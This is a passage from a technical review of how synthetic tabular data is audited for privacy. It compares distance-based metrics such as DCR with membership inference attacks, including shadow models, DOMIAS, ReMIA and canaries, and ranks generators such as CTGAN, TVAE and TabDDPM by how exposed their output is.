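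The researchers acknowledge that these cases are extreme and compare them to unit tests in software. An ordinary generator wouldn't repeat one row 5,000 times, but it could model the crowded middle of a population well and copy the isolated records. A TVAE might do this if it gave each unusual patient a separate region of codes. If 5,000 varied, neutral rows replaced the repeats, the closer-to-training share would be 51.1%, only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

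### The person from the Netherlands

The clearest example from a real generator is the only record, of 48,842 in the Adult census table, with the native country "Holland-Netherlands". Yao and colleagues ran a large set of membership inference attacks on unusual records, and this record had the highest AUC in tables from CTGAN and two simpler generators.

For each target, they trained 1,000 shadow models, half of them on data that included the target's record. They counted how many rows in each synthetic table matched that record on random subsets of columns, and trained a classifier to infer from these counts whether the record was in the training data. For the person from the Netherlands, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.94 on tables from CTGAN.

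CTGAN models trained on this person's record generated the value "Holland-Netherlands" in 92% of cases, and models trained without the record never did. CTGAN can output only the categories in its training table, so one synthetic row with this value proves that the person was in the training data.

An adversary who knew this would not need shadow models. The rule "answer member if the value appears" identifies 92% of members with no false positives, and its AUC is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96, slightly better than the trained classifier's. The value's absence is also informative, since it lowers the probability of membership to about 7% for an adversary who starts at 50%.

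At its real frequency, the value would have appeared in about 63% of the tables. CTGAN oversamples rare categories during training, which may explain the higher figure.

All of these tables passed both the 5th-percentile test and the combined test with the distance ratio and identical matches. The synthetic rows with the revealing value were not the closest ones to the person's record.

In a table with 15 columns, a mismatch in native country adds 1/15, or 0.067, to Gower's distance, which SDV's library SDMetrics uses. A synthetic row that shares a Dutch person's native country but differs in four other categories, such as occupation and marital status, is at a distance of 4/15, or 0.267. A row that has "United States" but otherwise matches the person exactly is at 0.067, a quarter of that distance, although it is no evidence that a Dutch person was in the training data.

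The leaked value can make a table look slightly safer. A synthetic row with "Holland-Netherlands" differs in country from every training record except one. Unless that record is its nearest neighbour, the row is up to 0.067 farther from the training table than it would be with a common country. In a table of 1,000 rows, one such row raises the mean DCR by at most 0.00007.

The table would still pass if rare categories had more weight, as they do when 0/1 columns are standardised. The Dutch rows would then be nearest to the right person, but three such rows in 1,000 would raise the share of rows closer to the training data by only 0.15 percentage points.

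### Average and worst cases

Distance tests summarise a whole table with a mean, a share or a percentile, so they measure average-case privacy (the risk to a typical person) rather than worst-case privacy (the risk to the most exposed person). Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that a model which generalises does not necessarily protect privacy.

Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, compared attacks on random people, on members of particular subgroups and on targets chosen to be as vulnerable as possible. Attacks on the most vulnerable targets were much more successful. In very homogeneous data, outliers were highly exposed even to attacks based on nearest-neighbour distance, so distance can work well against the right person. They also found that some generators, as in the Dutch case, take their possible output values from the input data, so an attacker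 can detect a record by checking which values occur.

A low average risk does not help someone with a rare diagnosis if the table exposes that diagnosis. An average is still useful for some purposes, such as comparing two versions of a generator or checking whether training has gone on too long. Differential privacy gives worst-case protection by covering every record, but the noise it requires usually distorts the statistics of outliers and small groups the most, as Ganev and De Cristofaro note.

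The tests also assess one finished table, while privacy depends on the process that produced it. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a lack of exact matches does not establish privacy. In the Dutch case, 8% of the tables from models trained on the person lacked the revealing value. Even an auditor who searched those tables for the value would not find it, although the same generator would probably reveal the person in its next table.

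Repeated releases increase the risk of a leak, even though each table could pass its own distance test. If a generator has a 20% chance of outputting a person's unique value in any one table, the chance that the value appears in at least one of ten tables is 89%.

Whether a table passes also depends heavily on chance. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 synthetic tables from the true distribution, without using any training record. Only 48% passed the DCR test, and only 27% passed all three tests. A publisher who kept drawing tables until one passed all three would need about four attempts on average, and would learn almost nothing about the generator from the pass.

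### What the proposed repairs fix

The most direct way to detect a small number of copies is to count only near duplicates. Majhi and Bagchi count the synthetic points that lie very close to a training point and subtract the number that lie that close to a holdout point. Their cut-off is a quarter of the median distance between neighbouring real points. This count detected ten copies among 500 images every time, whereas the share needed 50 copies. It also flagged none of the 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing, while the share flagged seven. The count would also detect the copying in the second counterexample, because 108 rows lie almost on top of training points.

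The cut-off does not work well for categorical tables. If real people typically differ from their nearest neighbour in two columns, a quarter of that distance is half a column, so only exact matches fall within the cut-off. The auditor then has to choose a looser one.

#### Scores for each record

Another repair is to score people individually. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a generator copies a training record x if it puts far too much probability in a small region around x. In their definition, a synthetic row is a copy if it lies in some ball B centred on x with

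q(B) ≥ λ · p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ

where q is the generator's distribution, p is the population's, λ is greater than 1, and γ limits how much of the population the ball may contain. With λ = 20, for example, the generator must produce rows in the region at least 20 times as often as the population does. Distant rows cannot cancel out copies under this definition, and the generator that copies 40% of the time gets a copy rate of 40%. But estimating probabilities in such small regions takes a lot of data and an assumption that the population's density is smooth. It also takes many samples from the generator, which someone with only the finished table cannot draw.

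The distance-based score from Pathak and colleagues takes less computation. They intend it for organisations that release new synthetic data every week from billions of records and have no time to train shadow models.

Individual scores help only if the auditor doesn't average them again. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a baseline metric that counts the training records whose nearest synthetic row is closer than their nearest holdout record, and reports a leak if the proportion is significantly above 50%. In the second counterexample, all 108 outliers meet this condition but hardly any other records do, so the proportion is about 11% and the table passes. *ReMIA* avoids this dilution in its own attacks by targeting isolated records.

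Scoring many people also produces false alarms. A 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 745 of the Charité's 745,380 training records even if the generator had copied none of them. The auditor can use holdout records as controls if they are comparable. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked images against unsuitable controls, they got 596 false discoveries among 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. A patient with a unique diagnosis may have no comparable holdout record. A score based on whole-row distance would still miss the person from the Netherlands.

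#### Checks for rare values

A check for rare values would find that person immediately. The auditor lists every category that appears in fewer than, say, five training records and looks for those categories in the synthetic table. Yao and colleagues accept that someone could design such a metric but object that it would cover only one kind of leak, since combinations of ordinary values can be equally revealing.

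With 15 columns there are 105 pairs, 455 triples and 1,365 sets of four to check. A rare combination is also weaker evidence than a rare category, because a generator can put two common values together without copying anyone. The auditor can again use the holdout as a baseline, counting how many combinations unique to one training record appear in the synthetic table, then doing the same for combinations unique to one holdout record. A higher count for the training records suggests copying, but this comparison is also an average and could miss the copying of a single person's record.

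#### Distances on selected columns

Auditors can also compute distances on only the columns that an outsider is likely to know. With three columns instead of 15, one mismatch adds 0.33 to the distance rather than 0.067, and mismatches in the other columns no longer hide a match on these three. Some software also measures what an outsider could infer about a sensitive column. SDV does this with its *DisclosureProtection* metric, and riskutility includes several such attribution measures alongside DCR.

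These methods depend on guessing correctly what outsiders know and which columns are sensitive. Using fewer columns also produces more coincidental matches, and once 5% of holdout records match a training record exactly, the 5th-percentile test cannot fail. Measuring distance only on the column that contains the leak can even hide it. On native country alone, every CTGAN row has a DCR of zero, because CTGAN generates only categories that appear in the training table. The row with "Holland-Netherlands" then has the same distance as the thousands with "United States".

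## Testing distance scores against membership inference attacks

If distances measure privacy loss, tables with worse distance scores should be easier to attack. Researchers check this by computing a distance metric for a set of synthetic tables, running membership inference attacks on the same tables, and comparing the results. The findings depend a lot on the attack, because attacks exploit different kinds of leak and make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows.

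### How the attacks work

The simplest attack scores a target record by its distance to the nearest synthetic row, so the attacker needs only the record and the published table. But the attack tends to misclassify people with common profiles as members of the training data, because their records would be close to many synthetic rows even if they had been left out of training.

A reference table of other real people from the same population helps to correct this. Suppose the nearest synthetic row is 0.02 away from a woman with a common profile and 0.10 away from a man with an unusual one. The plain attack picks her as the likelier member. If her nearest neighbour in the reference table is also 0.02 away, though, her closeness to the synthetic table is unremarkable. If his is 0.30 away, the synthetic table is surprisingly close to him. The corrected score is

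score(x) = distance to nearest reference record − distance to nearest synthetic row

which is 0 for her and 0.20 for him. Ward and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before both distances, which would penalise isolated people twice instead of correcting for their isolation.

Other attacks use the whole neighbourhood around the target. The Monte Carlo attack computes the share of synthetic rows that fall within a set radius of the target. The Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) pools the synthetic and reference tables, finds the target's nearest neighbours, and divides the number of synthetic rows among them by the number of reference rows. If three of the target's four nearest neighbours are synthetic, the score is 3. When the tables are the same size, a score near 1 is normal.

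DOMIAS uses estimated densities instead of counts:

score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x)

where p_S(x) is the density of synthetic rows around x and p_R(x) is the density of reference records there. A high ratio means that the generator produces rows like the target's more often than the population does. Gen-LRA also fits a density model to the reference table, but then adds the target's record and measures how much more probable the nearby synthetic rows become. This approximates the leave-one-out comparison in the definition of memorisation without refitting the generator.

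Shadow models directly compare a generator's output with and without the target's record. In extended-TAPAS, the version Yao and colleagues use, the attacker runs the generator on many tables drawn from an auxiliary dataset, half of them with the target's record added. The attacker then trains a classifier on the counts of matching rows and applies it to the published table to infer whether the target's record was in the training data.

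The counts can help detect leaks that distance scores miss. A synthetic row that shares only a patient's postcode and rare diagnosis may be far from her record when distance is measured over 15 columns. But if such rows appear only when her record is in the training table, the classifier will learn to use that pair of columns to infer her membership.

| Attack | What it measures | What the attacker needs besides the target's record |
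|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | Distance to the nearest synthetic row | Synthetic table |
| Monte Carlo | Synthetic rows within a radius | Synthetic table |
| Corrected distance, DPI | Closeness compared with a reference table | Synthetic and reference tables |
| DOMIAS, Gen-LRA | Density compared with a reference table | Synthetic and reference tables |
| Extended-TAPAS | Matches on subsets of columns | Synthetic table, large auxiliary dataset, the generator's software and settings |
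| White-box attack on a diffusion model | The model's errors on the target | The fitted model and auxiliary data |

### Exposed people in tables that pass

Yao and colleagues applied the shadow-model attack to the Adult dataset, the bank marketing data and a sample of the UK census. They generated synthetic data with CTGAN, a Bayesian network and IndHist, which draws every column independently from its observed frequencies. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, they attacked 100 outliers (records far from even their nearest neighbours), using 1,000 shadow models per target.

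In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed both the 5th-percentile test on DCR and a stricter test that adds the distance ratio and identical matches. Both exceptions involved the Bayesian network. On the UK census, 12% of its tables failed the stricter test and 1.1% failed the DCR test. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the stricter test and none failed the DCR test. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a considerable share of the targets, and for some, including the person from the Netherlands, it exceeded 0.8.

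Because these targets were outliers, the researchers also attacked all 1,000 training records, but only for the Bayesian network trained on Adult. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people, including 54 for whom it was at least 0.8, and every table again passed both tests. Many of the exposed people had not been among the outliers chosen in advance.

Chance cannot explain the 200 high AUCs. Each AUC compares about 500 tables made with the person's record and 500 made without it, so the AUC of a useless attack would have a standard error of about 0.018. An AUC of 0.6 is more than five standard errors above 0.5, and we would expect nobody among 1,000 people to reach it by chance. However, the training table was very small. The Charité's generator was trained on 745 times as many records, and generators usually leak less about each person when they have more data.

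So a synthetic table can pass the 5th-percentile test while a fifth of the people whose data it was generated from are measurably exposed. Yao and colleagues go further and conclude that distances provide no information about risk, but their experiments with these generators were not well suited to showing that.

On Adult, each person's AUC showed no relationship to the mean DCR of the tables used to attack that person. But all these tables came from the same generator, trained on the same 1,000 records with at most one replaced, so their mean DCR could hardly vary, whereas the AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1. The result confirms that one number for a whole table cannot identify the people at risk. It doesn't test whether mean DCR works for comparing generators, which is its usual use.

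The researchers also asked whether tables that fail are easier to attack than tables that pass. Only the UK census tables from the Bayesian network had enough failures to test this. For those, the researchers compared the attack's AUC on all the tables with its AUC on the 88% that passed. These two groups are almost the same, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. If an attack were right about 60% of the passing tables and 80% of the failing ones, it would be right about 62.4% overall, only 2.4 points higher than on the passing tables alone. Comparing the failing tables directly with the passing ones would have been a much stronger test.

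### Ten diffusion models

For diffusion models, Yao and colleagues switched to attacks that need fewer shadow models. They trained ten models with TabDDPM and ten with ClavaDDPM, a diffusion generator for linked tables, and produced one synthetic table from each. The attacks train 20 shadow models, record each model's loss on members and non-members, and train a neural network to tell the two groups apart. One version works from the synthetic table, and the white-box version also uses the model's parameters.

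All 20 tables passed the 5th-percentile test. On most of them, without access to the model, the attack identified more than 5% of members before wrongly flagging any non-member, and on some it identified more than 10%. With access, it identified more than 20% of members for every TabDDPM model and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models.

Each test had 200 members and 200 non-members, so 5% of members is ten people. If the attack ranked people at random, the ten highest scores would all belong to members less than once in 1,000 tries. The leak is therefore real, but the attack's false positive rate could be higher than the measured 0%. An attack with a 1% false positive rate would still flag none of the 200 non-members about 13% of the time.

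The correlations between mean DCR and the share of members identified tell us much less:

| Generator | Attack without the model | Attack with the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

If larger distances meant more privacy, these correlations would be negative. The largest is positive, so TabDDPM's tables with larger distances were, if anything, more vulnerable to attack. But each correlation comes from only ten models. The 95% interval around 0.47 runs from about −0.2 to 0.85, and the interval around −0.03 from about −0.65 to 0.6. Ten runs of the same generator also tend to have similar distances, which makes any relationship hard to detect, so these data can't show whether the metric is useless or moderately good.

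### A benchmark of 48 datasets

Ward and colleagues tested far more varied tables. They trained nine generators with default settings on each of 48 public datasets, and repeated this with five random seeds while keeping the split between training and test records fixed. They used ten types of attack, none of which required knowledge of the generator, on every synthetic table and kept the highest AUC. The correlation between this AUC and the closer-to-training share was 0.225.

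The share accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the best AUC (the squared correlation). Ward and colleagues conclude that the share is inadequate and auditors should use attacks instead. But their design makes a low correlation likely even if the share works well.

The researchers split the data 80:20, then halved the test records into a holdout table and a reference table. A generator that copied nobody would score 8/9, or 89%, if they measured the share against one of those halves, and 80% if they measured it against all the test records. They nevertheless treat 50% as the sign of a private table. Ties and sampling can also shift the chance level, by different amounts in different datasets. *CoRTeC* (2026), which describes a differentially private release method, avoids the problem of unequal table sizes by comparing 6,513 test records from Adult with a random 6,513 training records.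 The resulting shares were between 47% and 54%, close to the expected 50%.

Pooling the datasets matters even more. An invented example shows how it can hide a perfect relationship:

| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A: share | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Dataset B: share | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Best attack AUC, either dataset | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Within each dataset, the correlation between share and AUC is exactly 1, so an auditor could use the share to choose the safest table. Across all six tables, the correlation falls to 0.21, almost the same as in the benchmark, because most of the variation in the share comes from the difference between the datasets.

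The benchmark's averages suggest that something similar happened there. A generator's share typically varied by about 16 percentage points around its mean across tables, but the nine generators' means were all between 74.2% and 77.4%. The correlation between mean share and mean exposure to attack is 0.91, and the generators with the lowest and highest mean shares were the least and most exposed, respectively. Ward and colleagues write that the most exposed generators had the best shares, but their own averages suggest the opposite.

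Nine averages that differ by three points are weak evidence in favour of the share, and an auditor has only one table, not 48 datasets to average over. Ward and colleagues also note that TabSyn and TVAE had the same mean share, although attacks on TabSyn often identified about 25% more members at a fixed false positive rate. The correlation within each dataset would be more useful, after correcting the share for its chance level.

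Keeping the best of ten attacks also adds noise. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves 800 training records and 100 holdout records, so the AUC of a useless attack has a standard error of about 0.03. The best of ten independent useless attacks would average 0.55. Real attacks overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but the generators' best AUCs averaged only 0.54 to 0.59. Some of the variation the share did not predict was probably due to chance.

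### Where distances and attacks agree

Cheng and Bahmani (2025), in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, found some agreement between distance scores and attack results. They attacked TabDDPM and TabSyn on two of the datasets that Platzer and Reutterer used, online shoppers and credit default, and compared their results with closer-to-training shares that TabSyn's developers had published.

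| Generator and dataset | Closer-to-training share | Members identified at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM, online shoppers | 63.2% | 75.4% |
| TabDDPM, credit default | 52.2% | 5.7% |
| TabSyn, online shoppers | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| TabSyn, credit default | 51.2% | 1.7% |

The combination with by far the highest share was also by far the most vulnerable to the attack. However, there are only four combinations, and the shares come from different training runs than the ones attacked. When Cheng and Bahmani cut the credit data to the size of the shoppers data, the attack on TabDDPM identified 94.4% of members, but there is no published share for that smaller run.

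Cheng and Bahmani's attack also needed access to the model's denoising network and the true membership labels for a fifth of the records, which it used for training. The attack relies on the model making smaller errors on members than on non-members. TabSyn's errors were slightly larger on members, so the attack's failure there doesn't show that TabSyn is safe, as they acknowledge.

In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (2026), Fantino, Rondina and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino compared distances with attacks that need only data. They used Adult, COMPAS (a table of criminal defendants) and a table of 1,000 German credit applicants. They split each dataset in 30 different ways and trained four generators on every split: TVAE, CTGAN, CTAB-GAN+ and Mixup, which blends pairs of real rows. They then averaged the AUCs of the nearest-distance, density, Monte Carlo and DOMIAS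 attacks.

The closer-to-training share, a score based on the nearest-neighbour distance ratio, and Yale and colleagues' privacy loss all tended to rise with the average AUC of the attacks. Mixup accounts for much of this trend. Attacks on it reached an AUC of about 0.8 on the credit data, while attacks on the other three generators stayed below 0.6. Mixup's distance scores were also consistently bad. Distance scores could therefore identify a generator that stays very close to real rows, but exposure differed little among the other three, so there was little difference to detect.

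The distance metrics also produced a false alarm on COMPAS, where TVAE had high scores on the distance ratio and privacy loss but a low attack AUC. Fantino and colleagues think TVAE covered only part of the data, which changed the distances without giving an attacker anything to exploit. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) warns that DCR also exaggerates the risk when real records cluster tightly.

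The clearest agreement comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced the leak. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) copied set proportions of real records into synthetic tables, overfitted generators and varied the privacy budget ε. Most of the metrics rose consistently with the risk they had introduced. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, which makes synthetic data software. Distances are also best at detecting copies of whole records, so success on that test is little evidence that they can detect leaks through a few columns.

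Distance also works fairly well as an attack. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, the plain nearest-distance attack had an average AUC rank of 4.9 among the ten attacks, slightly better than DOMIAS at 5.2. In the Turin experiments, it was the most effective of the four attacks in most cases. Much of what distance tests miss is therefore present in the measured distances and is lost when an auditor reduces thousands of them to one figure.

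### Cheaper substitutes for shadow models

*ReMIA* describes an attack meant to be almost as sensitive as shadow models with a fraction of the computation. The auditor randomly splits the real records into two halves and trains the generator separately on each to produce two synthetic tables. The auditor then trains a classifier to tell which table a synthetic row came from, and tests whether it assigns the real records to the correct half.

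The halves differ only by luck, so the classifier can do better than chance only if the synthetic tables carry information about the particular records used to produce them, not just the population. Traces of individual records are faint, so the auditor deliberately overfits the classifier, stopping only when it separates the two synthetic tables with an AUC of 0.99. The method requires two generator runs, compared with 1,200 for a shadow-model attack on one person.

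Aindo's researchers compared the method with DOMIAS, shadow models and a distance metric on three datasets and eleven generators, including their own. They trained each generator on 1,000 records. The distance metric was the share of training records that are closer to a synthetic row than to any holdout record. For the shadow models, they targeted the most isolated record and a typical one in each dataset.

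| Generator and dataset | Distance metric | ReMIA's AUC | Shadow models, typical record | Shadow models, most isolated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, Adult | 76% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Synthpop, Adult | 57% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian network, California housing | 74% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Synthpop, UK census | 50% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| CTGAN, California housing | 9% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

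Only three of the 33 combinations of generator and dataset, shown in the first three rows, had a distance metric above 50% in every repetition. All three were highly exposed to attack, so a high score was a reliable warning. However, CTGAN on the housing data scored only 9%, and the attack on the most isolated record still had an AUC of 0.87, so a low score did not show that the data was safe. This version of the metric reaches 50% only if synthetic rows are as close to the training records as other real people's records are, so an inaccurate generator gets a low score however much it reveals about the training records.

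The result for the Bayesian network on Adult differs from that of Yao and colleagues, who used the same software library and number of training records but found that every table passed the 5th-percentile test. The networks may have had different settings, since the attack on a typical record was stronger in *ReMIA* than for nearly every record in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Still, the contrast suggests that a different summary of the distances might have flagged some of their tables.

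*ReMIA* detected risk in 24 of the 33 combinations and DOMIAS in 22. *ReMIA*'s scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with shadow-model attacks on the typical record, but only 0.17 with attacks on the most isolated one. The shadow-model results for the two records had zero correlation. The result of an attack on one person is therefore little help in predicting the result for another, and a method that averages over everyone can't replace a search for the most exposed people.

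Pathak and colleagues stay closer to DCR. To turn a person's distance d to the nearest synthetic row into a probability of membership, they fit one smooth curve to the members' distances and another to the non-members'. With equal numbers in both groups, Bayes' theorem gives

P(member | d) = f_member(d) / [f_member(d) + f_non-member(d)]

where the f terms are the heights of the two curves at d. Over 24 combinations of generator and dataset, the accuracy of the resulting guesses ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 97.5% for a Bayesian network on Texas hospital stays.

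Some of these results are surprisingly high. CTGAN reached 84% on the Texas data, where it had learned from about 460,000 records, although the other studies found CTGAN hard to attack except through isolated individuals. An auditor who gets such a figure should check that the split was random, because any systematic difference between the halves would look like a leak. Pathak and colleagues also report identifying at least 10% of members at a false positive rate of one in a million for a TVAE table of the UK census. They had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a rate. They also found the members' and non-members' distances statistically indistinguishable, which could not be true if a tenth of members stood out so clearly.

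The method requires knowing who the members are, as an auditor does. For outsiders, who lack this knowledge, Pathak and colleagues offer a version that treats the closest people as members when it fits the curves. It beat the plain distance attack at higher thresholds, but on hospital data it only approached the F1 score of 0.67 achieved by labelling everyone a member. They describe their method as 200,000 times faster than shadow models without loss of accuracy, but they compared only running times.

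### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a table leaks at least as much as the attack extracted, but a failed one may mean either that the table is safe or that the attack was weak. Fantino and colleagues concluded from their low AUCs that CTGAN is robust and that adding differential privacy would bring little benefit, but they used no shadow models and averaged over many people. Yao and colleagues had used shadow models on the same Adult data to expose the person from the Netherlands in CTGAN's output.

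Running several attacks reduces this problem. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, Gen-LRA was the best attack most often, but on only 25.4% of the tables, and every attack was the best on at least some. An audit using only one of them would therefore usually underestimate the risk. The full suite took about three minutes per table on average, so running time is no reason to use only one attack. Even the full suite may underestimate the risk, because none of its ten attacks uses shadow models and someone may invent a stronger attack.

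Shadow models take much more computing time, accounting for about 865 of the 882 hours that *ReMIA* reports. In Pathak and colleagues' timings, attacking ten people took between 5 and 21 hours, depending on the generator and dataset. The data requirement can be even harder to meet. *ReMIA* notes that one published evaluation used 75,000 records to attack generators trained on 1,000. The Charité had only a quarter as many holdout records as training records, so its auditors could train shadow models only on much smaller tables than the real one, and a smaller table usually leaks more about each person.

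Researchers disagree about whether such attacks are realistic. Ward and colleagues argue that outsiders seldom know which generator a publisher used, and that publishers can defeat shadow models by withholding this information. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, in their work on inserted risks, likewise say that attackers rarely have the access the strongest attacks need. An attack that uses a model's parameters does overstate the risk if the hospital publishes only a table. But scientific publications usually name the generator, as the Charité's did, and a secret can get out after the table is published, when it is too late to withdraw every copy. An auditor could reasonably report both what an attacker could do with the table alone and what more a better-informed attacker could do.

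Hospitals often hold patient records as linked tables, with one row per patient in one table and several rows per patient in another. *Finding Connections* (2026) reports that existing attacks do not successfully use the links between tables. A low attack score is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for linked tables than for a single table.

### Inserted test records

Auditors can avoid training a separate set of generators for each target by planting their own targets. Haney and colleagues recommend this approach, adapted from Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's method for auditing machine learning models. The auditor invents records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training table. After a single run of the generator, an attacker who has the synthetic table and the full list of canaries guesses which were included.

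Suppose the auditor makes 100 canaries and the attacker guesses 80 correctly. Under ε-differential privacy, the chance of a correct guess about any canary is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Eighty correct guesses therefore give an estimated lower bound on ε of ln(80/20) = 1.4. Allowing for luck, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 1. Canaries are a useful check on software that is meant to be differentially private, because this lower bound can be compared with the maximum ε the software is supposed to guarantee.

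An audit measures the average risk if its canaries are real records set aside at random, and estimates the worst-case risk if they are designed to be as vulnerable as possible. For CTGAN, each vulnerable canary could have its own invented country of birth, and the attacker would only have to look for those countries in the synthetic table. A few such canaries could reveal the type of leak that exposed the person from the Netherlands.

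Haney and colleagues report, without giving figures, that they successfully attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, including many that scored as safe on open-source metrics at default settings. Attacks using shadow models did especially well, and letting the attacker guess only when confident raised the success rate. As in the benchmark, no single attack was best in every case.

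Canaries change the training table, and rows based on invented patients may appear in the output. A hospital would therefore run the audit separately and publish a table from a run without canaries, so the audit tests the procedure rather than the published table. Auditing a single run may also miss some attacks that would succeed if the auditor retrained the generator many times, as Haney and colleagues acknowledge.

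If the generator has already run, the auditor can instead draw targets from the training and holdout records and ask the attacker to tell which set each came from. This needs no new training, but the auditor can no longer design the most revealing targets. Haney and colleagues found this a severe restriction because most of their successful attacks in this setting exploited a known quirk of the generator.

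## How the choice of generator and its settings change the risk

Every audit result describes one generator, fitted to one table with one group of settings. Researchers have compared generators on many datasets, but often at their default settings, so there is less evidence on how settings change the risk.

### Which generators are easiest to attack

Ward and colleagues provide the broadest ranking of generators, based on ten types of attack on tables that nine generators produced from 48 datasets. Six of the nine appear below, including two not mentioned earlier. An adversarial random forest divides the records into small groups in which the columns are roughly independent, then draws each column separately within a group. RealTabFormer is a language model that writes rows token by token.

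| Generator | Mean AUC of the best attack | Standard deviation | Members identified without a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 0.032 | 2.8% |
| TabDDPM | 0.548 | 0.042 | 2.7% |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 0.032 | 3.0% |
| Adversarial random forest | 0.564 | 0.041 | 3.3% |
| TabSyn | 0.569 | 0.057 | 4.3% |
| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 0.060 | 5.3% |

The AUC varies more between synthetic tables than between generators. RealTabFormer's AUC is 0.050 higher than CTGAN's, a difference smaller than RealTabFormer's standard deviation. If the AUCs were normally distributed and independent, a table from TabSyn would be more exposed than one from CTGAN only about 65% of the time. A hospital therefore can't infer the risk of its own table from which generator it used.

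The averages are more precise than single results. If we treat the 48 datasets as independent observations, RealTabFormer is about five standard errors above CTGAN, and TabSyn and the random forest are nearly three above it. CTGAN, TabDDPM and TVAE are within 0.007 of one another, which is too close for the benchmark to rank them. All three are close to 0.55, the average we would expect from the best of ten independent attacks that guess at random on a dataset of 1,000 rows.

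Ward and colleagues conclude from the last column that every architecture makes 2–5% of the training records perfectly detectable. Chance inflates these figures too. With 100 holdout records, an attack that scores records at random ranks about 1% of members above all the holdout records, and the best of ten independent random attacks ranks about 2.9% above them. Larger datasets reduce this effect, but some of the 2.8% for CTGAN is probably due to chance. The higher figures for TabSyn and RealTabFormer are better evidence, because all the generators faced the same datasets and attacks.

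Other studies agree that CTGAN is hard to attack on average, but they disagree about TabDDPM. In the income experiment by Golob and colleagues, TabDDPM's table leaked far more about the training records than the tables from CTGAN and TVAE. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, TabDDPM was as hard to attack as CTGAN. Golob and colleagues trained on only 1,000 records, which may explain part of the difference. Ward and colleagues used the default settings of Synthcity, a library of generators, which may have ended TabDDPM's training before it fitted the data closely.

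In the Turin experiments by Fantino and colleagues, avoiding Mixup mattered far more than choosing among TVAE, CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+.

### Distance gives a different order

Ward and colleagues' benchmark has no Gaussian copula. Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, compared one with TabDiff, CTGAN and TVAE on six financial datasets. These are their results for Adult:

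| Generator | Similarity of single columns | Accuracy of a classifier | Random-baseline score | Overfitting score | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 0.885 | 0.516 | 0.321 | 0.882 | 0.491 |
| TabDiff | 0.972 | 0.684 | 0.246 | 0.872 | 0.507 |
| CTGAN | 0.855 | 0.718 | 0.102 | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| TVAE | 0.862 | 0.769 | 0.020 | 0.890 | 0.496 |

The classifier learned from synthetic rows to predict real people's income. Its accuracy is an average over the two income groups, so guessing gives 0.5. Training on real records gave 0.818. The next two columns are SDMetrics scores, the first comparing DCR with that of random rows and the second with a holdout. A higher score is supposed to mean safer data in both columns.

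TVAE looks by far the least private by the random-baseline score, with the lowest score on five of the six datasets. On Adult, however, the higher the classifier's accuracy for a generator, the lower the generator's score, which suggests that the score mostly penalises generators for producing realistic records. In the holdout comparison, TVAE has the best score of the four generators, although the differences are tiny.

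TVAE also tends to favour common profiles. In a dataset of bank customers, 20.3% had left the bank, but only 13.4% of TVAE's synthetic customers had. A generator that favours common profiles puts more of its rows in crowded parts of the data, where synthetic rows are close to real ones, so its distance to closest record (DCR) falls even if it hasn't copied any real rows.

Zuo and colleagues found that both distance scores depended more on the dataset than on the generator. The copula can serve as a control because it has too few parameters to copy whole rows. On a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, its overfitting score was only 0.614, which means that about 69% of its rows were closer to the training records than to the validation records. Copying can't explain this, but unequal table sizes may have contributed, because the researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and kept 10% for validation.

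Of the 18 overfitting scores for the other three generators, only three are more than 0.05 below the copula's score on the same dataset. On the bank customer data, TVAE scored 0.703 and the copula 0.921. On the German credit data, TabDiff scored 0.777, TVAE 0.853 and the copula 0.918. These are the two smallest datasets, with 10,000 and 1,000 records, and one would expect the most copying with small datasets.

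TVAE's score on the bank customers is the clearest warning. If copying caused the whole gap, almost a quarter of the synthetic rows would be copies, but TVAE also fitted this dataset badly. If its rows cluster around a few real customers, the score depends heavily on whether those customers happened to be in the training table.

The shadow-model attack was too weak to settle the question. Zuo and colleagues took an arbitrary record, gave it a wrong label, and trained ten pairs of shadow generators, one in each pair with the record and one without. A classifier then used the frequencies of values in each column to tell which tables came from generators trained with the record. One ordinary record among thousands barely changes those frequencies, and the classifier usually gave the same answer for every table. Accuracy near 0.5 is therefore expected whether or not the generators leaked.

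### Whether low risk only means poor data

Faul and colleagues used the random-baseline score on their 359 patients. They also trained a model on each synthetic table and measured its error in predicting real patients' cardiovascular risk when blood pressure and cholesterol were missing.

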